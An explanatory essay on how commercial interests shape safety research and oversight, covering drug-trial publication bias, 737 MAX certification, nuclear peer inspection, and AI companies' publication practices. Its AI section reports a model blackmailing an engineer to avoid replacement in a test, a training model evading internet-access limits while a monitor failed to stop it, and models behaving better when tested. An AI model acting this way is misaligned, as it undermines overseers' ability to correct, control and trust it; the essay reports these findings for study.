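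Defenders of industry trials can reply that companies often run better trials than universities, and the figures on blinding support them. Companies also have more money. *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guide to writing trial protocols, cites a median cost of $21.4 million for an industry-funded phase 3 trial, the large kind that usually precedes approval. Trials funded by Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Research cost about £1.3 million on average. The British figure isn't limited to phase 3 trials, so the two aren't directly comparable, but the gap is very large. The extra money pays for more patients and closer monitoring, and a small academic trial can easily miss a real benefit.

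This is a good argument for letting companies run trials, but a weaker one for letting them choose the competing drug and decide what to publish. A large budget makes a biased comparison more precise but doesn't reduce the bias.

### The missing antidepressant trials

A company seeking approval for a drug from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must submit the results of all its trials, including the failures, so the agency can count unpublished trials that doctors who rely on journals cannot. Turner, Matthews and colleagues obtained the agency's reviews of 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, with 12,564 patients, and then searched the journals for each trial (*Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, 2008).

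| FDA's verdict on the trial | Published as positive | Published as not positive | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive (38 trials) | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Negative or questionable (36 trials) | 11 | 3 | 22 |

In the published articles, 48 of 51 trials appeared successful (94%), but the FDA judged only 38 of the 74 trials successful (51%). The drugs did help, but their average benefit over placebo was 32% larger in the journals than in the FDA's data, at 0.41 standard deviations (a unit for how widely patients' scores vary) compared with 0.31. For individual drugs, the excess ranged from 11% to 69%.

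*The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases on the apparent efficacy* extended the count to 105 antidepressant trials. Only 15 were published with a negative result, and five of those had an abstract concluding that the treatment worked, which could mislead someone who read only the abstract.

Turner and his co-authors could not tell whether companies had withheld the missing studies or journals had rejected them. Jeffrey Drazen, who edited the journal that published their work, said it had tried to print more negative results and that a third of the trials it published in 2003 were negative, according to KFF Health News' *Pharmaceutical Companies Often Do Not Publish Negative Results From Clinical Trials*. Some companies replied that they posted results on their own websites, Medical News Today reported. The study had no comparison group of university trials, so it cannot show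 that companies hide failures more often than academics do.

The 2022 update covers 30 trials of four newer antidepressants, approved between 2008 and 2013. The FDA again judged half of them positive, and journals published all 15 of those. The journals openly reported seven of the 15 negative trials, or 47%, up from 11% for the older drugs (four of 37 by the update's count, which differs slightly from the original's). The average exaggeration fell from 0.10 to 0.05 standard deviations, and it disappeared in an analysis limited to doses that the FDA had clearly approved.

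The improvement was uneven. Turner and colleagues found no selective reporting for the two newest drugs. But for vilazodone, approved in 2011, journals published both of the successful trials and none of the five that failed. The FDA, which at the time normally asked for two convincing trials, had seen all seven when it approved the drug. Its decision may have been reasonable, but doctors reading the journals could not weigh the same evidence.

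### Heart trials before and after registration

A trial registry is a public database in which researchers describe a trial, including its primary outcome, before it starts. Others can then check whether the researchers reported the results and whether they changed the primary outcome. A 1997 law created the main US registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, which opened in 2000.

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) covers 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI), a US public body. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) showed a significant benefit on the primary outcome. Of the 25 published from 2000 onwards, two (8%) did. Researchers had registered all of the later trials in advance and none of the earlier ones.

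Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some other heart-related outcome. If researchers had been free to make that outcome the main one afterwards, nearly half the trials might have reported success, which is not far from the earlier rate. This suggests that registration mattered, but registration and the date changed together in this sample, so nobody can separate their effects. Over the same period, ordinary heart care had improved, leaving new treatments less room to help, and the institute had become more closely involved in running trials. Kaplan and Irvin consider these explanations and say they can't show that registration caused the decline.

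Disappointing results are common in very large trials anyway. *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials* covers 120 of them, and only 33 significantly favoured the treatment on the primary outcome.

The heart trials also complicate the case against companies, because industry co-sponsorship made no difference to the chance of a positive result. Public money paid for most of this research, but 23 of the 25 later trials had some industry funding or donated drugs, and nearly all of them still reported no benefit. If researchers chose flattering outcomes before 2000, they did so in publicly funded trials. Scientists have their own reasons to want a discovery, so a rule against changing the outcome measure is useful whoever pays.

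### Registration, results and raw data

Registration spread after an international committee of journal editors announced in 2004 that they would require it for publication. The next year, registrations rose by 73% in five months. A 2007 US law made registration compulsory for many trials and required their sponsors to post basic results. But compliance was patchy. By 2022, according to Turner and colleagues, the government had left more than $5 billion in accrued fines uncollected, and many journals that supported the registration rule still published trials registered late or not at all.

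Their list of newer antidepressant trials gives some reason to think registration helps. Of the 30 trials, 22 had a public registry number, and all 22 appeared in a journal in some form. Six of the eight unregistered trials never did. The trials' age could partly explain the difference, since older trials were less likely to be registered and companies were then less used to publishing failures. Oostrom also concludes that registering trials in advance may be effective against sponsor bias.

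The FDA has more leverage than a registry because a company can't sell a drug without its approval. It receives protocols before trials begin, which makes it hard to conceal a trial or switch its primary outcome. Companies must also submit data on individual patients, so the agency's statisticians can rerun an analysis instead of trusting the company's summary. But regulators still depend on what researchers tell them, and in the Gelsinger case James Wilson withheld the monkey data.

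The public sees less trial data than the FDA does. For *Initial Severity and Antidepressant Benefits*, researchers requested the FDA's files on six widely prescribed antidepressants. The files lacked the average changes in patients' scores for nine trials, all of which had failed to show a significant benefit. The researchers found the missing figures for four of these trials on GlaxoSmithKline's website, which gives some support to the companies' defence of their websites. Approval files also leave out trials that a company runs after its drug is on the market.

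Journals increasingly ask authors to disclose what the funder did. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guide to reporting trials, asks for the funder's exact role in the design, conduct, analysis and reporting. One of its model disclosures states that the drug company Merck helped design the study, analyse the data and write the report. Readers can treat such an article with more caution, but they still can't see trials that the company never published.

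Under a newer system called Registered Reports, a journal reviews a study's question and method and makes a preliminary decision on publication before the study begins. A disappointing result is then no reason for the editors to change their minds. More than 300 journals in various fields offered this by late 2021, but the major medical journals had been slow to adopt it.

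## Aircraft certification and nuclear power

David Robinson led the writing of the safety reports that OpenAI published with its major launches. He resigned in October 2026 and explained why in an essay for *The Atlantic*, "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken". He had spent three and a half years at the company, overseen the reports for 12 launches and helped draft its Preparedness Framework, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*. He argued that AI companies should work more like nuclear plants or busy airports. Engadget's *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants* quotes him as saying that such places have "layers of redundancy and careful, time-consuming planning", so that an ordinary human error does not lead to disaster.

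Robinson's main target was what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, in which the company releases a system, watches what goes wrong and strengthens the safeguards. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026) quotes him as writing that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error". But the method guarantees some errors, and they become more serious as models become more capable. He cited the attack on Hugging Face in the summer of 2026 and a later incident in which a model in training got around limits on its internet access. A monitoring system alerted staff to the later incident but failed to shut the model down automatically, as it should have, according to Globes' *בכיר נוסף עוזב את OpenAI ומזהיר*. Robinson added that Anthropic, too, had admitted to accidentally disabling safeguards through wrong settings.

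Robinson did not blame his colleagues, whom he called smart and hard-working. Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* sets out the two changes he asked for. He wanted AI companies to rely more on safety expertise from other fields, and he wanted researchers to develop the science needed to make sure that models choose safely when nobody is watching, before anyone builds much more capable systems. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* reports that he felt he should have stayed to fight for a different approach, but thought the pace of work made that nearly impossible.

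OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving live monitoring (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*). A spokesperson said, "We pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down", and the company had just shelved a model that failed its safety tests. But OpenAI would still decide for itself when to slow down, which nuclear operators and aircraft makers cannot do. Even in those industries, though, companies' own employees and competitors do a surprising amount of the checking.

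### Boeing employees who act for the regulator

Before an airline can fly a new type of aircraft in the US, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify that the design meets its safety rules. The manufacturer and the agency first agree on which rules apply. The manufacturer then writes certification plans, which set out the tests and calculations that will show compliance with each rule. Its engineers do this work, and somebody acting for the FAA decides whether the evidence is good enough.

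The person who checks an engineer's work on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) is often another employee of the manufacturer. Federal law has long allowed the agency to delegate certification decisions to qualified private individuals, and a 2005 rule extended this to whole units inside companies. Boeing has run one of these units since 2009. Before then, the FAA appointed engineers at the company and dealt with them directly. Under the new system, Boeing chose and managed them. At the time of the 737 MAX, it had about 1,500 of these "authorised representatives", and the FAA office that oversaw them had about 40 staff.

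The FAA delegates certification work because it can't do it all itself. In March 2019 its acting head, Daniel Elwell, told senators that taking back all the delegated work would require roughly 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion. Manufacturers also employ many of the people who understand the designs best. Governments would have the same difficulty with AI models, so an AI regulator might realistically delegate too.

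An authorised representative at Boeing acts for the government when she decides whether a flight control system complies with the rules, but Boeing pays her salary and her managers want the aircraft certified on time. Safety researchers at an AI company face the same conflict, but they don't have her legal authority.

### The 737 MAX

Two new Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases a faulty sensor indicated that the nose was too high, so software called MCAS repeatedly pushed it down, and the pilots could not recover. Boeing had added MCAS because the MAX's larger engines changed how the aircraft handled in some manoeuvres. The software relied on one sensor at a time, although the aircraft had two.

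The House transportation committee's final report on the crashes, published in September 2020, described several occasions on which authorised representatives knew something important and did not tell the FAA. One had raised concerns inside Boeing about repeated activation of MCAS and the effect of faulty sensor data, both of which were central to the two crashes. Colleagues dismissed the concerns or did not investigate them thoroughly. In a simulator test in 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted activation and judged the outcome catastrophic. Boeing did not give the test result to the FAA, whose guidance allowed engineers to assume that pilots would react within four seconds.

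Boeing also had a commercial reason to make MCAS sound unimportant. Airlines wanted to move pilots from older 737s to the MAX without expensive simulator training, and Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if regulators required that training. In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, the company admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group that decides what training pilots need. Prosecutors charged only one of the two, and a jury acquitted him.

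In November 2016, four months before the FAA certified the MAX, Boeing surveyed its authorised representatives about undue pressure. In the results, which the House committee obtained, 39% of respondents perceived undue pressure and 29% were concerned about the consequences of reporting it. These results don't show how many representatives changed a decision because of pressure. The second figure is perhaps the more damaging, because when that many employees worry about the consequences of reporting, a manager can conclude very little from receiving few reports.

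Boeing had competent people who asked the right questions, but it had no reliable way to get unwelcome answers to people who could act on them. The FAA contributed to the failure. According to the Transportation Department's inspector general, the agency at first delegated 28 of the MAX's 87 certification plans to Boeing, but by November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91. The House committee also found that FAA managers had overruled their own technical experts in Boeing's favour, in one case over protecting the MAX's rudder cables from engine debris.

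### Changes in the law

Weeks before the first crash, Congress had passed a law encouraging the FAA to delegate more. Congress reversed that policy in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The FAA must now approve each employee whom a manufacturer selects to act on its behalf. A supervisor at an airliner manufacturer who interferes with such an employee's work can face a civil penalty. Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information about their designs, and the law protects their employees who report safety violations. The FAA must also check a manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react before delegating decisions on critical systems.

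A legally required review of Boeing, published by a panel of outside experts in 2024, shows how hard it is to protect employees from their own company. Boeing had reorganised its certification unit to make interference more difficult. The panel considered this an improvement but found that managers could still retaliate through pay and through the rankings that determine who is laid off in a downturn.

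In January 2024, shortly before that report came out, a panel covering an unused door blew off a 737 MAX in flight because factory workers had not put back the bolts that held it. The FAA capped Boeing's production of the aircraft at 38 a month, which cost the company a lot of money, and did not relax the cap until late 2025. The accident is weak evidence about whether the new rules work, because they mostly concern design.

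### Three Mile Island and the warning that never arrived

On 28 March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, and cooling water escaped from the reactor. The operators misread their instruments, believed the system had too much water and cut back the emergency supply. About half of the core melted. The plant released little radiation, but the accident badly damaged public confidence in nuclear power.

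Operators at another plant, Davis-Besse in Ohio, had made the same mistake 18 months earlier, but their reactor was running at low power and survived. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which had designed both reactors, recognised the danger. In a February 1978 memo, the engineer urged the company to warn its customers not to cut off the emergency water too soon. The memo stalled in internal discussion and, as at Boeing decades later, an employee's warning did not reach the people who needed it. The presidential commission on Three Mile Island, chaired by John Kemeny, concluded that proper instructions could have prevented the accident.

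Utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979, partly to spread lessons from one plant to the others. David Victor, a policy professor on its advisory board, argues in the Los Angeles Times' *There's precedent for regulating AI. Look to nuclear power* (2026) that after Three Mile Island, operators realized one firm's poor performance would destroy confidence in them all. He said in KPBS's *What can nuclear power's past tell us about AI safety?* that they were "all hostages of each other", a phrase the political scientist Joseph Rees had used as the title of his 1994 history of INPO. Bhardwaj's *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe* also recommends that AI companies learn from the nuclear industry's experience.

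### How competitors came to inspect each other

Roughly every two years, an INPO team spends about two weeks at each US nuclear plant. The team, which includes experienced staff from other operators, watches people work, examines equipment and interviews employees, then rates the plant from 1 (best) to 5. INPO keeps the ratings from the public but presents them to the industry's chief executives at a private meeting, so executives whose plants are rated poorly have to face peers who know the ratings.

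The ratings also affect the premiums charged by Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, an insurer that the operators jointly own, so a well-run plant costs less to insure. Claims come out of the members' shared fund, which gives every member a reason to want the others' ratings to be accurate.

The Price-Anderson Act, a federal law, spreads the cost of harm to the public across operators even more directly. If damages from an accident exceed the plant's own $500 million of liability insurance, every operator in the country must contribute up to about $158 million for each reactor it owns, payable over several years. A company with ten reactors could owe nearly $1.6 billion for an accident at another company's plant, far more than it costs to lend an engineer for a two-week inspection.

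In 1980 US reactors produced about 56% of the electricity they could have produced by running at full power all year, and since the early 2000s the figure has been around 90%. Emergency shutdowns also became much rarer. Not all of this improvement can be attributed to INPO, because federal regulation also became stricter after 1979 and operators gained decades of experience.

The profit motive may have helped as well. Catherine Hausman's *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (2014) examined plants that regulated utilities had sold to companies competing in electricity markets. Safety did not get worse after the sales, and by some measures it improved. Such a company loses revenue every hour that a plant is unexpectedly shut down, so some of the maintenance that prevents accidents also pays for itself. Profit and safety align less well when a repair requires a long shutdown and the danger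 seems remote.

### What INPO's secrecy costs

INPO's defenders say that staff speak more frankly to inspectors when their words will not appear in a newspaper or a lawsuit. This is plausible, but people who live near a badly rated plant never learn of the rating. In 1984 a project of the consumer group Public Citizen asked the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, for the INPO reports it held. The NRC refused, and INPO argued that openness would make the industry less candid. In 1992 a federal appeals court ruled that the NRC could keep voluntarily supplied information confidential if the supplier did not normally publish it.

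Secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking whether private pressure works. In Rees's account of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, peer pressure became far more powerful once the government had shut the plant. INPO had criticised the plant for years without much effect. In 1987 the NRC ordered it to close after learning that control-room operators were sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the owner's board a scathing assessment, and the company's top executives soon left.

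The NRC can itself be too lenient. In late 2001 its staff, worried about cracks in reactor parts at Davis-Besse, drafted an order requiring the operator to shut down and inspect by the end of the year. The agency instead let the plant run until February 2002. Workers then discovered that leaking acid had eaten through about 15 centimetres of steel on top of the reactor, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure. The NRC's inspector general found that the agency had allowed the delay largely to limit the owner's financial losses. INPO's inspections had also missed the corrosion.

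### Safety culture

Robinson thought OpenAI had the wrong culture. He wrote of "unimpeded optimism about being able to solve problems as they arise", and of a need for humility that does not come naturally to people who have succeeded through confidence. The nuclear industry calls what he found lacking "safety culture", a term that advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency introduced after the 1986 Chernobyl disaster. In 1991 they defined it as the attitudes and organisational habits that give safety the attention it deserves, ahead of everything else.

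The term "safety culture" is useful because it covers behaviour that a technical inspection can miss, such as whether a junior engineer contradicts a senior one. But it can easily become circular, because investigators find after an accident that the safety culture was poor, and their main evidence is often the accident itself. Surveys help somewhat, since Boeing could have acted on the 39% figure in its survey two years before anyone died. But a company that wants to prove it has changed its culture also has reason to run surveys, put up posters and give speeches. How a company responds when an employee says something is unsafe is more informative, and that depends on conditions outsiders can check.

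### What made employees' judgments count

The clearest of these conditions is the power to stop work. US rules give licensed reactor operators the authority and the duty to shut a reactor down, without a manager's permission, if they believe it is unsafe. Ed Pierson, a senior manager at the 737 factory, had no such power. In the summer of 2018 he warned that exhausted workers were making mistakes and urged his superiors to halt production. He later testified that when he said the military would stop in such conditions, the head of the factory replied that the military was not a profit-making organisation. Production continued, though nobody has shown that the problems he described caused the crashes.

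At AI companies, senior leaders hold this power. OpenAI's executives have halted training and held back a model, but under the 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, an internal safety group makes recommendations and the company's leaders decide. No frontier developer has publicly given individual safety researchers the authority of a reactor operator. Automatic shutdown is also weaker at AI companies. Sensors in a nuclear plant can trigger a shutdown without waiting for anyone to read an alarm, but OpenAI's monitor failed to do this. Robinson's comparison is most convincing here because the remedy needs no new science.

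Employees also need a regulator who can act when their managers won't. The NRC keeps inspectors at every plant, and workers can go to them directly. In 1996, after engineers at the Millstone plant in Connecticut complained of retaliation for raising safety problems, the agency ordered the owner to hire outsiders to oversee how it handled such complaints, and did not let the idle reactors restart until it was satisfied. AI developers don't need approval from any US agency before they release a frontier model. Six large AI and chip companies have promised the White House that they will "self-police", according to Tom's Hardware, and a federal task force has 120 days to recommend what the government should do. California passed a law in 2025 that requires large developers to report serious safety incidents to the state and protects employees who raise concerns about catastrophic risks. Researchers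 can take their concerns to state officials, but those officials cannot stop a release.

Engineers argue more effectively when they know how a system can fail. Nuclear engineers can list the pipes that might break and estimate how often they will. A 1975 federal study identified small leaks and operator error as serious risks, and both occurred at Three Mile Island four years later. AI researchers know some of the ways models fail, such as behaving better when they detect a test, but they have no comparable list and can't yet calculate most of the probabilities. Robinson concedes this in the second demand. MCAS shows the danger of copying certification anyway, because it was a new function and was approved on a wrong assumption about how pilots would respond to it.

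Much of this knowledge comes from accident records. Airliners carry flight recorders, and an independent federal board investigates crashes and publishes its findings. Nuclear operators must report significant events to the NRC, and INPO circulates the lessons. AI companies have the beginnings of such a record. OpenAI disclosed both incidents Robinson cited, and state reporting rules may lead to more disclosures. But no independent investigator can demand a frontier AI company's logs after an accident, and because models change constantly, a few years of incidents give limited guidance about what might go wrong next.

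Losses shared by the whole industry gave nuclear operators a reason to listen to each other's inspectors. AI companies share the fear of a public backlash, as Anthropic told investors, but they have no common insurance fund, and no law makes one developer pay for another's accident. They also compete much more directly than US utilities did in 1979, when most were local monopolies and a company in Georgia lost no customers by teaching one in Ohio to run its reactor better. An AI developer that gave a rival similar help would help it win business.

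Victor acknowledges this difficulty, writing that few AI firms will want to lend out key employees or let their secrets out. He suggests recruiting engineers who worry about AI and paying them well enough to stay as full-time reviewers. They could avoid the conflict of interest in inspecting a competitor, but the field changes so fast that they would need continual access to the companies' work to remain experts.

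## What AI companies study and publish

Most of what outsiders know about safety research at AI companies comes from papers and reports that the companies choose to release. If commercial interests shape this work, companies probably publish less than universities on the harms of AI products in everyday use, and some company researchers have probably met resistance from managers when they wanted to publish something.

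### Counting the papers

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) examines 9,439 papers on generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code) from January 2020 to March 2025. The papers came from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six US universities (Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, Berkeley and Washington). The team found most of them in OpenAlex, a free database of research. OpenAlex has no Anthropic papers, so the team also collected research from Anthropic's and OpenAI's websites.

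To find the safety research, the team first searched titles and abstracts for words such as "safety", "fairness" and "evaluation", which roughly halved the set. They then used an OpenAI language model to judge whether each remaining paper was actually about safety or reliability. This left 1,178 papers, 795 from universities and 383 from companies. The model also sorted the papers into eight categories, using only their titles and abstracts. Strauss and colleagues do not report checking these labels against human judgments.

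Many papers have authors from several institutions, so the team divided the credit. If two of a paper's four authors work at OpenAI, the paper counts as half a paper for OpenAI. By this measure, safety made up 16% of the companies' papers and 12% of the universities'.

AI companies concentrated on two categories of research, alignment and model testing, and both grew quickly over the period. Research on ethics and bias, such as whether a model rates job applicants differently by race, came mostly from universities, and the companies' interest in it declined. Throughout, the companies published little on policy or on harms that appear after a model is released.

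Company papers averaged 78 citations each, compared with 22 for papers from the universities, and OpenAI's averaged 278. A company that neglects a subject may therefore also make it less visible to everyone else, although citations can reflect fame as much as influence.

### Harms in everyday use

The team also searched all the generative AI papers, not just those on safety, for keywords on eight topics it considered high-risk in products already on sale. Only 4% of company papers (67 of 1,527, after dividing the credit) and 6% of university papers (217 of 3,578) matched. The percentages in the table are shares of each group's total.

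| Topic | University papers | Company papers |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 53 (1.5%) | 9 (0.6%) |
| Misinformation | 53 (1.5%) | 8 (0.5%) |
| Finance | 36 (1.0%) | 9 (0.6%) |
| Accuracy, including invented facts and coding errors | 28 (0.8%) | 24 (1.6%) |
| Influence on users, including flattery and persuasion | 16 (0.4%) | 6 (0.4%) |
| Advertising, marketing and hiring | 16 (0.4%) | 5 (0.3%) |
| Disclosure and auditing | 15 (0.4%) | 7 (0.5%) |
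| Copyright | 3 (0.1%) | 2 (0.1%) |

Both groups neglected these topics, so the profit motive can't fully explain the neglect. The companies were well behind the universities on medicine and misinformation, about level on influence over users, and ahead on accuracy, to which they devoted twice the universities' share. Customers pay for accurate answers, so commercial interests may encourage research on some harms and discourage it on others. Without the accuracy papers, the totals would be about 3% for companies and 5% for universities.

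None of the papers on influence covered addiction or people forming relationships with chatbots. By then, the chatbot company Character.AI faced lawsuits alleging that its bots had encouraged teenagers to harm themselves. Only four papers in the dataset addressed moderation and filtering, although companies rely on both to block harmful requests in their products.

University researchers have difficulty studying how AI systems are used because the companies hold most of the records. Strauss and colleagues argue that the companies have little reason to publish findings from those records, since evidence of bias or manipulation could help someone sue them. Strauss and colleagues also attribute the lack of research to a common belief among safety researchers that the greatest danger comes from future systems acting on their own. Counting papers doesn't show whether researchers avoid a subject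 because it might hurt sales or because they sincerely think another subject matters more.

The researchers recommend giving accredited outsiders access to records of real use, with legal protection for the companies that share them. They work for the AI Disclosures Project, so they probably favoured disclosure before they began the study. The recommendation doesn't depend on the exact percentages, though, because outsiders would need the data even if companies published twice as much.

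### What a count leaves out

The 4% figure is rough because the search could undercount some topics and overcount others. The search terms for medicine were "hospital", "health insurance" and "clinician", so the search would miss a paper about patients that used none of those words. The finance search matched any paper that mentioned finance, so it could have counted one that used a language model to predict share prices. The study classed only 18% of the finance papers as safety research.

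The team also used two AI models to estimate how many papers on testing dealt substantively with products in use. The share was somewhere between 15% and 35% and was about the same for companies and universities, so this check gives less reason to single out companies.

The count also excludes system cards, which affects companies most because universities don't release them. But developers can publish these reports late. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, calling the early version experimental, and published a short safety report about three weeks later. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025) reports that 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter in August accusing Google DeepMind, the company's main AI laboratory, of breaking its safety commitments. Counting system cards would raise the companies' totals but wouldn't show whether the results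 appeared in time to be useful.

Unpublished studies are harder to account for. Researchers could count unpublished antidepressant trials because regulators had a list of the trials, but nobody keeps a list of the safety studies that AI companies begin. Some studies go unpublished for innocent reasons. Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher, told Transformer that people who expect human-level AI within two years may feel they can't be "standing around writing". Other studies may never start because researchers expect the company to block publication.

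Publication fell between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind. The team suggests that DeepMind may have held papers back for competitive reasons, but also that it was shifting from research to product development. Microsoft, Carnegie Mellon, Berkeley and Washington also published noticeably less. Universities don't have a commercial chatbot to protect, so secrecy probably doesn't explain the whole decline. People who have been through publication review can better explain how it works.

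### Google and Timnit Gebru

In 2020 Timnit Gebru co-led Google's AI ethics team. She and colleagues inside and outside the company wrote a paper about large language models, the technology behind today's chatbots. They warned about the energy the models consume, the prejudices they absorb from internet text, and the risk that readers will mistake fluent writing for understanding. Google was already using such models in its search engine.

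Managers told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google employees. She asked who had reviewed it and what they had said, and wrote that she would arrange a date to leave if Google would not meet her conditions. Google replied that it accepted her resignation immediately. Gebru said the company had fired her.

Jeff Dean, who ran Google's AI research, said Google rejected the paper because the authors had submitted it for internal review a day before the deadline instead of the required two weeks, and because it left out research on making models more efficient and less biased. Colleagues replied that Google often approved papers at short notice and that its reviewers normally looked for confidential information, not gaps in the literature. Dean may have been right about the gaps, but conference reviewers are there to catch such problems, and authors can usually fix them with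 a few extra paragraphs. The paper appeared in March 2021 as *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*.

Later in December 2020, Paresh Dave and Jeffrey Dastin reported for Reuters that Google had introduced an extra review for "sensitive topics" that year. Researchers had to consult legal, policy and public relations staff before pursuing subjects such as facial analysis or sorting people by race, gender or politics. A senior manager reviewing a paper on software that recommends content, such as YouTube videos, told its authors to "take great care to strike a positive tone", but added that they need not hide the real challenges.

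A company has legitimate reasons to consult lawyers about studies that sort people by race, since the data may be sensitive and the research could do harm. Asking a public relations department to help decide whether a study should begin is harder to defend. In early 2021, Google's managers promised staff they would improve the process.

### Slower papers at Google DeepMind

DeepMind was once known for sharing its research freely. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported, citing seven current and former researchers, that it had introduced stricter vetting and more bureaucracy, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). DeepMind now held "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months, and researchers often had to convince several staff members that a paper was worth publishing. Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding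 Back Release of AI Research* (2025) quotes one researcher who could not imagine the company releasing "the transformer papers" today. Google researchers published the transformer design in 2017, and OpenAI built its GPT models on it.

A six-month wait is an understandable business decision, since Google would rather not immediately give OpenAI a better training method that Google paid to develop. But ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* notes that some papers never came out. According to Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*, researchers also said that DeepMind had held back work showing weaker performance by Google's own models and work exposing weaknesses in OpenAI's. Poor test results do little to help a rival build a better model, but they help customers choose which model to use.

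DeepMind told the *Financial Times* that its updated policies preserved its teams' ability to publish. A person close to DeepMind denied that it blocked papers on security flaws, and said it gave the affected company time to fix a flaw before publishing. The accounts of seven people can't establish how often DeepMind suppresses a result, and some of the seven may have been annoyed about their own papers. But they included current employees, who had something to lose by talking.

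In August 2026, a Google spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that DeepMind would keep its autonomy in research, and disputed reports that power was moving from the laboratory's London base to Google's headquarters in California. Autonomy from headquarters would not necessarily make publication easier, since DeepMind now has its own products to protect.

### An economist leaves OpenAI

Tom Cunningham studied the economic effects of AI at OpenAI and helped write a study of how people use ChatGPT. He left in September 2025. In a farewell message to colleagues, he described a tension between doing serious research and acting as the company's "de facto advocacy arm", according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025), which relays reporting by *Wired*. At least one other economist on the team also left. Anonymous sources said OpenAI had become more reluctant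 to publish work on economic harms such as job losses and preferred favourable results. A recent OpenAI report had claimed that the company's AI saved users 40 to 60 minutes a day.

OpenAI denied suppressing research. A spokesperson said the company had expanded its economic work since hiring its first chief economist, Aaron Chatterji, in 2024, and that the team studied disruption as well as benefits. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, wrote to staff that OpenAI should talk about hard subjects, but that because it puts AI into the world, "we are expected to take agency for the outcomes". DigiconAsia reported that he wanted the company to develop solutions as well as identify risks.

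Kwon's position is reasonable when the company can fix the problem. If a model leaks private data, for example, its developer should fix it. But OpenAI cannot fix the labour market, so an economist who has to wait for a remedy before publishing evidence of job losses could wait a very long time. Kwon did not say that researchers must wait, but staff could easily take the message that way.

The team's reporting line makes the problem worse. Chatterji reports to Chris Lehane, the chief global affairs officer, who also directs OpenAI's lobbying on AI regulation. A study forecasting large job losses could make that lobbying harder, and the economists would not need a ban to notice this. Having the team report through the head of research would at least remove this conflict, though probably not the wider pressure to help the company.

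Miles Brundage, who had advised OpenAI on policy, left in October 2024 partly because he wanted more independence and "more freedom to publish", as he wrote in *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*. He still considered OpenAI an exciting place for many kinds of work. Cunningham now works at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. Both men could keep working on AI after they left, but without OpenAI's internal data.

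### Bad news that companies published

AI companies also publish findings that make their own models look bad. In May 2025 Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 described a test in which the model worked as an assistant at a fictional company. It read emails indicating that an engineer would soon replace it with another AI system and that the engineer was having an affair. When the emails stated that the new system shared the model's values, the model threatened to expose the affair in 84% of runs. The testers had deliberately left it few other ways to avoid replacement, so the figure does not estimate how often Claude would do this in ordinary use.

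OpenAI had released its o3 model a month earlier, with a system card that contained a less dramatic but commercially more awkward result. The company was promoting o3 and a smaller new model, o4-mini, as its most capable models yet. On a test of questions about people, o3 gave false answers 33% of the time, about twice the rate of the older o1, and o4-mini did so 48% of the time.

Anthropic, which sells an AI assistant to programmers, published another awkward result in 2026. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin asked 52 software developers to learn an unfamiliar programming tool, some with an AI assistant and some without. Those who used AI averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for the others, and were not significantly faster. The experiment was small and measured learning over a short session, but it studied real users, which the earlier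 paper counts suggested was missing from company research.

In July 2026, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* reported that limited use by the company's own staff had exposed failures in a model that could work for long periods without supervision. Pre-release tests had missed these failures. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on the failures, added monitoring of the model's whole course of action, and then restored limited access. In this case, an unwelcome result did change a decision. OpenAI also presented the episode as support for gradual deployment, which David Robinson attacked when he resigned that October.

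A company can benefit from publishing bad news, so these disclosures differ in how much they prove. Frightening results about powerful models suit Anthropic's reputation for caution, and critics suspect that it benefits from them. David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused the company of using fear to win regulations that would favour it, according to eWeek. The results on false answers and programmers' learning reflect badly on something the company sells, so they are stronger evidence that staff can publish against its interests. But we can't tell from a few disclosures how many similar results went unpublished.

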